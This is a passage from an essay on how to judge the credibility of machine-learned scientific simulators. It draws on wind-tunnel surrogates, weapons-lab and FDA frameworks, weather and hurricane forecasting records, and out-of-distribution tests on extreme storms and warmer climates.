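Even the wind-tunnel data needed care. The experimenters had applied grit to the wing to make the airflow turbulent, and wrapping the grit around the front cut the best lift-to-drag ratio by 20 to 30%. Kirsch and colleagues compared the different grits before using the data, since a modeller who picked the wrong measurements could reject a good model or accept a bad one.

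The developers estimated numerical uncertainty from the differences between separately trained networks, and left out uncertainty in the inputs. They also wrote a datasheet for the training examples, so that later users could learn the source and limits of the data without asking them.

Kirsch and the same collaborators have since kept several points out of the training set to test an estimate of the surrogate's validation error. This is good practice, though it is still new and the problem they used is familiar and needs few resources. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi wrote in the published version of the first study, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* (2024), that evidence for the credibility of surrogates "has yet to reach a standard form".

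### The error that nobody knows how to estimate

Kirsch and colleagues could measure the parent's error because a wing fits in a wind tunnel. Without the tunnel they would have had to estimate it, and a physics-based model has an advantage in making such estimates. A glaciologist can treat conservation of mass as certain and the friction law as doubtful, vary the friction law, and see how far the forecast for 2100 moves. This gives a numerical estimate of the forecast's uncertainty, though its quality depends on how well the glaciologist has identified the doubtful parts of the model.

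Jakeman and colleagues concede that estimating model error is an unsolved problem for a purely learned model. No part of such a network corresponds to friction, so the glaciologist has no obvious place to represent uncertainty about it. Developers have methods for making a network estimate its own error, but those methods have little information to use if the network was trained only on data from the glacier under today's climate.

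This is a serious weakness in the case for the older rules. A developer can follow every other recommendation and still be unable to say how wrong the model might be in untested conditions, which is what the user most wants to know. Jakeman and colleagues deserve credit for acknowledging this. This weakness is also a practical reason to keep written equations wherever people trust them, as He and colleagues did in their hybrid ice model.

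### What the weapons programme allows

The US weapons programme reached a cautious conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), which set out how the part of NNSA that develops the laboratories' simulations planned to use AI. Its authors came from all three laboratories and NNSA.

Ahrens and colleagues reported that surrogates had produced solutions up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation with little loss of accuracy. They hoped AI would speed up design, manufacturing, inspection and the search for the causes of defects. But they acknowledged that training a model well may take tens of thousands to millions of examples, while the laboratories have few full-scale experiments and a limited number of old underground tests. They planned to fill the gap with the output of existing simulations. Many of the resulting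 networks would therefore be at least partly surrogates, and would inherit errors from those simulations, as the wing network did.

Ahrens and colleagues listed bias, interpretability and explainability among the open questions, and wanted to combine work on them with existing methods of verification and validation. Until the laboratories settle these questions, their rule allows AI in high-consequence decisions only for "validated solutions" or in a workflow that keeps a human involved.

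Like the maturity scorecard, this rule puts the burden of proof on the new method, which seems right when an error could be so serious. But Ahrens and colleagues set no test for when the questions are settled. Keeping a human involved protects against errors only if that person has an independent way to notice them. An engineer can check a network's prediction for a part against bench tests, but can check a prediction about the complete weapon mainly against other simulations and the archive.

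They expected AI to help reduce design margins in the specifications for a weapon's environment before experimental data are available, but this benefit is in tension with the rule. In QMU, the margin protects against errors that nobody has found. Engineers therefore need better evidence for a learned simulator that helps justify a thinner margin than for one that leaves the margin unchanged.

### The drug regulator's version

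Civil regulators face similar questions but have more data. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft seven-step framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company states the question, defines the model's exact role (its "context of use"), assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

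The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA illustrates this with two invented examples. In one, a drug under trial can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The decision relies entirely on the model and a mistake could kill somebody, so the risk is high. In the other, a vision system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong fill level would also be serious, but staff independently measure a sample from each batch. The decision therefore relies less on the model, and the risk is medium.

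A company can make it less risky to rely on a model by adding other evidence, without improving the model itself. Weapons laboratories do something similar with partial tests and records of past tests. The builders of a waste repository can do less of this, because no one can measure what will happen over the next 10,000 years.

FDA took its first three steps from a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote for physics-based models of medical devices. This is the clearest case of a regulator applying the older rules to AI, but FDA borrowed only the steps that come before anyone checks the model. The plan that follows is new, and in it FDA asks for details such as the network's structure, its training data and the reasons for choosing it. FDA also rejects some machine-learning researchers' use of "validation" to mean tuning a model, as do Jakeman and colleagues.

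Engineers have started to borrow the framework back. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Credibility Assessment of Computational Models*, Behandish, Stinville and colleagues apply its steps to AI that predicts how well metal alloys will withstand long use. The predictions take days, while direct measurement takes weeks or months. Because measurements can still check the predictions, alloys are a better place to try out such a framework than a system that nobody can test.

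FDA has not finished its guidance on AI in drug development. In mid-2026 *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's web page for its publications on the subject, still listed the January 2025 draft. FDA (2026) had released ten general principles with the European Medicines Agency in January. The commissioner who had pushed hardest for AI then stepped down, and the agency's chief AI officer also left. The acting commissioner said that AI was still a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the draft, told Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work.

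### Reactors, and one set of rules for both

Nuclear safety is closer to the weapons problem, since nobody wants to test a reactor by letting an accident happen. Engineers want to run their accident simulations many times, but the programs are slow, so surrogates are attractive. In *Towards the reliable use of metamodels in critical systems*, Bousquet and Iooss (2026), of the French electricity company EDF, start from the verification and validation procedure that nuclear safety studies already use. They assess a surrogate for conformity, robustness, explainability and transparency, with separate methods and criteria for each. Their case study is on the reliability of passive systems, which can move heat without pumps.

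In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes a single framework for all models that predict physical quantities. Kaizer has reviewed more than 30 safety simulations for the commission and chairs the ASME subcommittee on machine learning. He treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people have knowledge beyond the data. He argues that existing frameworks may miss kinds of error that nobody has seen before, because they rely on past experience, so he would start from a set of axioms that any credible model must satisfy.

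Developers of learned simulators can fairly object to being held to a standard that physics codes have missed. In 2009, the National Academies found that the weapons laboratories did not in practice estimate the grid errors in their own codes. A single framework answers this objection by requiring both kinds of simulator to meet the same standard.

In an earlier talk, *Developing a Universal Error Assessment Framework for Modeling and Simulation*, Kaizer defined a "complete set" of errors. If somebody knew every error in the set exactly, they could correct the simulation to match the real system. The invented wing shows what this involves. Suppose the network predicts a drag of 98, the parent program gives 100, the parent's equations would give 101 if the program solved them exactly, and the wind tunnel measures 110. Then

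$$98 - 110 = (98-100) + (100-101) + (101-110) = -2 - 1 - 9$$

A learned simulator's predictions contain three errors. The first is the difference between the learned simulator and the parent simulator it was trained on, which anyone can find by running the parent. The second is the parent's numerical error, which a finer grid can estimate well. The third and largest is the model error, the difference between the parent's equations and the real physics, which nobody can measure without the wind tunnel. The older rules are very good at dealing with the first two.

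Kaizer says that measuring a model's errors does not by itself make the model credible, because someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable and how rough the estimate of that error can be. He suggests basing that decision on simulations that people have found credible in the past. Reactor engineers can compare many of those simulations with experiments on parts of the system. Where nobody checked the past simulations, the method would only pass on earlier reviewers' opinions.

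## The case for judging a learned simulator by its forecasting record

Most people trust tomorrow's weather forecast without knowing how it was made, and they have good reason to, because next-day forecasts are usually right. The same argument could let developers of learned simulators avoid a problem that Jakeman and colleagues left unsolved, how to estimate a purely learned model's error. If a network has made thousands of forecasts and people have checked them all, its users already have a measured error and may not need to know how the network works.

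### A process that nobody can follow

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) turned this everyday attitude into a theory they call computational reliabilism. They started from a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys had raised, which is that a large simulation takes far more steps than a person could follow, so nobody can justify its result by checking them all. If that were the only kind of justification, nobody would be entitled to believe any large simulation, including the physics-based programs at the weapons laboratories as well as neural networks.

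Durán and Formanek adapt a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from a bad machine, gives the drinker reason to expect another tomorrow, even if the drinker doesn't understand the machine. In Durán and Formanek's version, a scientist is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

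In "Grounds for Trust", Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They illustrate agreement with two epidemic models, one that represented individual Italians and one that moved groups of people between regions. The models agreed closely on when an epidemic would peak, but the second put the share of people affected 5 to 10% higher, so a health official would have more reason to trust the predicted date than the predicted share.

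The theory requires more than a good record, although people often summarise it as if a good record were enough. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the theory as the view that people may trust a model with a history of correct outputs. Durán (2025), who extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*, explicitly asks for more than a track record. The model must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up.

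Durán gives the example of a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their ID photos. It scored 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. He argues that this score gave nobody a reason to believe the network's classification of any particular person, because nothing known about crime connects it to facial features.

A weather forecast is much harder to get right by accident than a test on data held out of training. Grote and colleagues stress how much discipline developers need to avoid looking at that data. Forecasters don't need that discipline, because a network can't be trained on weather that hasn't happened yet.

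### How a network learns from past weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based forecasting system and a learned one side by side. Both start from an "analysis", an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Forecasters make it by combining observations with a short physics-based forecast, which fills the gaps between instruments. They have also produced an archive of analyses for past decades, called ERA5.

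Developers train the learned system by giving a network the analysis for one moment, comparing its prediction for six hours later with the analysis for that time, and adjusting its weights to shrink the difference. According to ECMWF (2026), they trained the current version on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, which contains about 64,000 six-hour intervals, and then on more recent analyses. In a real forecast, the network starts from today's analysis, predicts the next six hours, and uses its own output as the next input. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.

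Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly. A good ensemble spreads out about as much as it is likely to be wrong. To reward this, developers use the continuous ranked probability score. If the $M$ members of an ensemble predict temperatures $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and the true temperature is $y$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

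and lower is better. The first term is the members' average error, and the second gives credit for disagreement among them.

In an invented example, one ensemble's two members predict 18 and 22 degrees, and both members of a second ensemble predict 20. If the temperature is 23, the first ensemble scores $3-1=2$ and the second, which was overconfident, scores 3. If the temperature is 20, the first scores $2-1=1$ and the second scores a perfect 0. Over many days, the network scores best if its spread matches its real uncertainty. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), ECMWF trained the first version of its learned ensemble on a close variant of this score. The second version applies the score at several spatial scales.

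The choice of score affects what a forecast looks like. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two equally likely towns. A forecaster who names one town will be right half the time and wrong by 20 millimetres in both towns the other half, so the average squared error is 200 per town. A forecaster who predicts 10 millimetres for both towns is always wrong by 10, so the squared error is 100 per town. The second forecast scores better, although it describes something that cannot happen. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore tends to blur storms. When ECMWF updated the version that makes a single forecast, its developers accepted slightly worse scores of this kind in return for less smoothing, because they thought sharper forecasts were more useful.

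Nobody wrote physics equations into these models, but physics still enters through their data. ERA5 is partly the product of a physics-based program, and ECMWF's network starts every forecast from the physics-based system's analysis, so its good record belongs to both the network and that system. Journalists often leave this out when they say that such models use only history and no physics, as Michigan Public (2025) did of Google DeepMind's hurricane model. Researchers also often score learned forecasts against analyses, so comparisons with instruments are more convincing.

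### The record in 2025 and 2026

ECMWF put its single learned forecast into daily service in February 2025, and ECMWF (2025) announced the 51-member ensemble on 1 July. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced both with second versions and stopped running four earlier learned models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet and Aurora), which it had kept as experiments. Those four models had helped to show that learned forecasts could compete with physics-based ones.

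The second versions also predict ocean waves. In tests against buoys and satellites, the learned system's medium-range errors in wave height were about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based wave model, according to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026). This adds roughly a day of lead time, so a five-day forecast from the learned system is about as good as a four-day forecast from the physics-based model. ECMWF also found that the learned forecasts of snow cover were better.

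The most closely watched record is for hurricanes. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare many models and then issue an official forecast. In 2025, their first season with Google DeepMind's model, that model had the lowest track errors, meaning its predicted positions were closest to where the storms went. Models predicted widely different paths for Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica that October. Slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency, show that DeepMind's forecasts for the storm were as good as the official ones or slightly better, and much better than those of any other individual model.

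DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones. In early October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

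Part of the 30% gap may reflect different aims. Official forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because evacuation decisions depend on them. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in September had much lower errors than the official ones but jumped around at first. Still, the official forecasters could see DeepMind's output yet predicted storm tracks less accurately, which makes DeepMind's lead more impressive.

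DeepMind's model was about level with the official forecast on intensity in 2026, and both trailed a method that blends the best models and corrects their recent biases. ECMWF's learned model tracked storms about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than assuming a typical storm. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the intensity error to a third when they applied it to the 2025 season. That season had already revealed the fault, so a new season will be a better test.

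These records are still far better than any a weapons laboratory could have. ECMWF's learned ensemble runs four times a day, so in nine months it produces more forecasts than the United States has conducted nuclear tests, and each forecast can be checked against the observed weather within about two weeks. Successive forecasts resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate tests, but there are a great many of them.

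### Reliable over which cases?

The main objection to computational reliabilism is that a process is reliable only over some set of cases, and a single forecast belongs to many such sets. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* pressed it against theories like Goldman's in the late 1990s.

Suppose a model predicts whether the next day will be dangerous. Over 1,000 days, it is wrong on 10 of the 990 ordinary days and on 8 of the 10 days with violent storms. It is right on 98.2% of all days but on only 20% of the storm days. Someone facing a storm should use the 20% figure, but that figure comes from only ten days, and the record has no figure for a storm worse than all ten.

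ECMWF's 2025 results show this problem, since the same model had an excellent record for a storm's track and a very poor one for its strength. The DeepMind average for 2026 also seems narrower than its coverage of the Atlantic and the Pacific suggests, because no Atlantic hurricane formed until October and every hurricane in the average was a Pacific one.

A version of this objection also arises in machine-learning theory. Grote and colleagues explain that the standard guarantees about a model's accuracy hold only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement.

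A natural fix is to count only the past cases that resemble the one at hand. This works well for next Tuesday's weather because the archive is full of similar days. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, and small differences can matter a lot. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing learned models did worse after ECMWF improved its physics-based system. The upgrade also improved the analyses, the estimates of the atmosphere's state from which the learned models start, so the models' inputs changed even though the atmosphere had not.

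The developers retrained the learned models on older data mixed with five months of trial output from the new system. This helped, but the new single forecast still had errors up to 30% larger than its predecessor's for near-surface Arctic temperatures when they scored each version against its own analysis. The upgrade had changed how the physics-based system treats snow on sea ice, and five months of examples were not enough to learn the difference. The new learned ensemble still generally beat the physics-based system on these temperatures when measured against observations.

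The upgrade also makes it unclear which forecasting record applies. The first learned ensemble was in service for about ten months before its successor replaced it. Users of the new one can appeal to its own short record, the longer record of the whole family, or the record of learned weather models in general. They will need to look inside the models to know how much the old record still counts, and here the critics have a good case. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. A drinker can't tell from a hundred good espressos whether the machine would work on a mountain, where water boils at a lower temperature, but could tell from how it heats the water.

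### From next week to the end of the century

Developers now use similar networks to simulate decades of climate and to estimate how often unprecedented extremes will occur. Neither use has a record like that of weather forecasts.

There are decent reasons to expect the skill to carry over. The laws of physics will be the same in 2100, so what a network has learned about how moist air rises and condenses will still apply. The training data are also more varied than any one place's history, because each analysis covers the whole globe. A summer day in Paris late this century may resemble a day in Seville now, and a network that has learned from Seville may be able to forecast it. Likewise, a storm that would break every record in one region may be ordinary in another, or may combine familiar conditions in a new way.

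Hurricane forecasts offer some support. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) count three Atlantic storms of Category 5, the strongest class, in 2025. Only 2005 had more. DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts in that unusual season. But Category 5 storms were already in the archive, so this is better evidence that the model can handle rare events than that it can handle new ones.

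Builders can also add simulations of warmer climates to the training data, or keep the equations they trust and have the simulator learn only the rest, as He and colleagues did for Humboldt Glacier. Either choice makes the simulator depend more on physics-based modelling and less on its own forecasting record.

All of these reasons concern how the atmosphere works and what the network has learned about it. Computational reliabilism was attractive because a good record seemed to make such reasons unnecessary, but here the justification depends almost entirely on them. Durán and Formanek more or less accept this. They write that climate scientists have too little data to rely mainly on validation, so the justification comes largely from expert knowledge. Elsewhere they call expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself. They also warn that a method with a history of success in one domain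 may be unreliable in a completely different one.

Researchers can partly test how different a warmer climate is for this purpose, for example by withholding the strongest storms from training. The comparison with Seville is weakest for the hottest places on Earth, because no hotter place exists today from which a network could have learned their future climate.

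## Does accuracy under tested conditions carry over to untested ones?

A good forecasting record helps with a new case only if that case resembles the ones in the record, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it does. In 2009 the National Academies committee said it was "not clear how to assess the proximity of a new problem" to past experiments, and left the question to expert judgement.

Researchers can at least test a learned simulator by training it on part of the data and checking its accuracy on the rest. Most such experiments concern weather and climate, where researchers have enough measurements to set some aside.

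### Why distance is hard to measure

With one input, distance is simple. If engineers have loaded a beam with up to 10 tonnes, a load of 11 tonnes is closer to their experience than a load of 20. With many inputs, almost everything looks unusual in some way. Suppose a case counts as routine in one input if its value falls in the middle 90% of past values. If there are 20 inputs and they vary independently, the share of cases that are routine in all of them is

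$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

so 88% of perfectly normal cases look odd in at least one respect. With 50 inputs the figure is 99.5%. The 2009 committee noted that even drawing a fair sample from so many inputs at once was an unsolved problem, and that the weapons laboratories did not attempt it.

Because real inputs are not independent, a case can have every input within its past range and still be new as a combination. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The southerly wind and the humidity were both high for the area but not unprecedented. Together they carried more moisture north than had been recorded in the region before. An average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours on a 100-kilometre square around the city, compared with a maximum of 33 in the previous four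 decades.

This storm was clearly outside the tested range for Dubai. But storms of the same type had dropped as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and a global weather model trains on all of them, so it isn't obvious whether the storm was outside the model's tested range. Sun and colleagues call an event a "regional gray swan" if it is unprecedented where it happens but stronger events of the same type have occurred elsewhere, and a "global gray swan" if none have.

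### Hiding the strongest storms

The cleanest experiment on this question is about tropical cyclones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model that needs relatively little compute to train, on different versions of the ERA5 archive for 1979 to 2015. In one version they deleted every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. To separate the effect of the missing storms from the effect of having less data, they also made a version with a random quarter missing but every strong storm kept.

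Researchers trained five copies of the model on each version of the training data, 25 copies in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each copy made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting states.

| Missing from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms intensify, though somewhat too little |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | About as good as with all the data |
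| Strong tropical storms everywhere | Storms stall at roughly Category 3, or weaken |
| Strong storms in one ocean basin only | Storms in that basin intensify, many of them to Category 5, but less accurately than with all the data |

The third row shows a clear failure. When the copies trained without strong storms started from a cyclone already stronger than anything in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, their forecast pressures stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, while almost all the forecasts from the copies trained on strong storms fell below 970, the threshold for Category 5.

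The copies trained without strong storms were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of Category 5 storms. The usual checks would therefore have missed the large difference in accuracy under untested conditions.

In the fourth row, the successful case, Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, so the model could still learn from strong storms in other basins. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. The researchers had not taken this for granted, because the inputs implicitly encode location and the network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

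Their explanation is that cyclones in different basins are all driven by the same mechanism, the heat released by condensing water. The archive without strong cyclones still contained plenty of winter storms from outside the tropics, which also reach very low pressures. But these storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and they did not help at all. So for a Category 5 storm to fall inside the tested range, the archive had to contain a strong storm of the same kind, not just a similarly low pressure.

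This result comes from one model, which is old by the field's standards. Sun and colleagues expected newer models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way.

### Dubai, and storms inside the range

The 2026 study gives some support for this with a newer model. GraphCast and ECMWF's learned system both forecast more than 50 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead, beyond the local record of 33, and GraphCast forecast more than 40 eight days ahead. The learned models were not unusual in catching the storm, since ECMWF's physics-based system also forecast it well, but no one could have determined from its equations whether the learned models would.

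To find out how GraphCast had predicted Dubai's storm, Sun and colleagues capped rainfall at 30 millimetres in the archive's records of every similar storm outside the Dubai area, then continued training the model on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres, but it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global scores hardly changed. They concluded that GraphCast had learned about Dubai's storm from stronger storms elsewhere, which they call translocation, and had not extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker ones.

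The first half of this conclusion is more secure than the second. Deleting the cyclones only removed information, but capping the rainfall gave the network false examples, in which strong storms never drop more than 30 millimetres. Even a network capable of extrapolating would have learned that ceiling, so the cyclone experiment is better evidence against extrapolation.

Forecasts can also be wrong for storms within the range of the training data. Sun and colleagues looked at the five heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which each dropped 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours. The training archive contained one that dropped 126 millimetres, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres. The researchers attribute part of this shortfall to the way such networks tend to blur fine detail, which flattens the peaks of intense rain.

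Better data can fix some of these faults. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But its peak winds were too weak, and less accurate than the physics-based ensemble's. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the learned models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better analyses. The weak winds may therefore have come from ERA5 rather than from an inherent difficulty with extremes.

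The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones, the related model that hurricane forecasters have used since 2025, added a database of observed cyclones to the training data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the model's intensity forecasts then beat those of HAFS, a specialised high-resolution physics model. This improvement came from extending the range of tested conditions, which isn't possible when no measurements exist.

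### Record heat, and two ways to score it

In April 2026, the evidence on extremes looked bad for learned weather models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected every case in which the temperature or wind at a place went beyond the ERA5 range for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The paper compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

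Across all the weather of 2020, most of the learned models were more accurate than the physics-based forecast. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based forecast was more accurate at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their predictions were capped near the old extremes. The physics-based forecast's error on cold records stayed nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues think the difference arises because the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while the equations hold for weather that nobody has recorded.

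Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. Developers had trained the learned models to minimise squared error, so each forecast is an average of the possible outcomes, like 10 millimetres of rain for both towns, and is milder than the worst of them. The physics-based forecast is a single possible outcome, which may overshoot. Looking only at days when a record fell also favours forecasts that sometimes overshoot. To address this second problem, Zhang and colleagues had repeated the test on cases where the forecast, not the weather, broke the record. The physics-based model still did better, but this check does not remove the mismatch between an average and a single outcome.

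Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score to grade the probability each ensemble gave to a record. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). In forecasts three days ahead, two DeepMind models, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, scored 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

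These results depend partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses often disagree about extremes. In 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records and the operational analysis about 796,000, but about 317,000 appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for records at one of the two times of day. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations. The learned models did better there too, although half of the station records were hotter than anything in their ensembles.

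The later study is the better test of how well the two kinds of system forecast record heat, and the learned ensembles are currently ahead. It covers one year and one variable, so it does not show whether they would also do better on wind and cold. It is also weaker evidence about untested conditions than the word "record" suggests, because most local heat records resemble regional gray swans, which the models can learn about from other regions. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation.

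### Weak comparisons

Unfair comparisons have long been a problem in research on learned simulators, and they usually favour the simulators. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had used a weak version of one for the comparison.

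In an invented example, a network solves a problem in one second with an error of 1%. A standard program takes 100 seconds on a very fine grid, with an error of 0.01%. The developers report a hundredfold speed-up, but on a coarser grid the standard program would have reached 1% error in half a second, faster than the network.

McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers under-report negative results, so when a network fails outside its training range, the developer may never report it.

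The 79% figure describes articles on fluid equations up to 2024, and it would be wrong to apply it to the weather models, whose developers usually compare them with ECMWF's system, one of the strongest available. Even there the choice of baseline matters. Forecasting centres rarely publish a raw ensemble, and when Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based one, its score for heat records improved by 14%. WeatherNext 2's error was 76% of the raw ensemble's and the corrected ensemble's was 86%, so the lead over the corrected version is

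$$1 - \frac{0.76}{0.86} \approx 0.12$$

or about half of the original 24%. The learned model still wins, but anyone deciding what to rely on should use the 12%.

### Training on winter, testing on summer

The closest thing so far to an answer to the 2009 committee comes from Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*. They wanted a number for the distance between two sets of conditions that anyone could calculate in advance, and they chose the energy distance. If $X$ and $X'$ are random draws from the old conditions, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new ones, it is

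$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many draws. Suppose spring days are 10 or 12 degrees and summer days 20 or 22, all equally likely. A spring day and a summer day differ by 10 degrees on average, and two days from the same season by 1, so the distance is $20 - 1 - 1 = 18$. If the seasons were identical it would be zero. The same formula works with many variables at once.

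Future climates can't be measured yet, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used the change between seasons as a stand-in for climate change. To check first whether this was reasonable, they trained 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall, once on cool seasons and testing on warm ones, and once on 1979 to 1988 and testing on 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the networks that handled the change of season better also handled the change of climate better.

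They then trained 336 networks, each on one season, to replace clouds and other small-scale processes in a climate model. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season itself. If a winter-trained network has an error of 3 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 2, the ratio is 1.5, meaning the winter-trained network's error is 50% higher. Across regions, seasons and network designs, the ratio rose with the energy distance.

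A modeller could use this kind of result to estimate how much accuracy will be lost at a given distance. But the networks learned from a physics-based simulation, not from measurements, and in some cases the error did not rise with distance, apparently because one number for the overall change can hide what happens to the few inputs that matter for a particular output. The change of season is also only a guide to which models are more robust, and it can't be used to predict how large the error will be in 2100.

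### Warmer seas

Modellers can simulate a warmer world directly by raising the sea temperatures in the simulator's inputs. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) covers eight learned climate models from six groups. All trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2014, received observed sea temperatures as input, and simulated the atmosphere up to 2024. Most reproduced the average climate better than a conventional physics-based model, though nobody had fitted that model to ERA5.

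The groups then reran the models with every sea 2 degrees warmer, and again with every sea 4 degrees warmer. The physics-based model predicts that the air will warm with the sea and that land will warm more. Two learned models, NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM, came fairly close to this. Two others predicted warming, but not the extra warming over land. Three more predicted too little warming over the oceans and, implausibly, that the land would get colder.

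Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found that learned models could get land warming wrong even within the training years. ERA5 shows land warming by 0.96 degrees between 1981 and 2014. Most physics-based runs warmed by 0.63 to 1.06 degrees, while most learned runs ranged from a cooling of 0.28 degrees to a warming of 1.18 degrees.

Some learned models also got the right answer for the wrong reason. The organisers had barred carbon dioxide as an input because a network can use its steady rise to track the date. Baxter and colleagues tested an earlier model, ACE2-ERA5, which does receive it. With the observed carbon dioxide, the model reproduced the warming over land. When they held carbon dioxide constant but let the seas warm as observed, the land stopped warming. In the physics-based models, holding carbon dioxide and other outside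 influences fixed reduced the land warming only from 0.90 to 0.60 degrees. ACE2-ERA5 had matched the record by linking the trend to the wrong input, carbon dioxide. It would probably go wrong in a future where carbon dioxide levels off while the seas keep warming, and users could not tell this from its match with the past.

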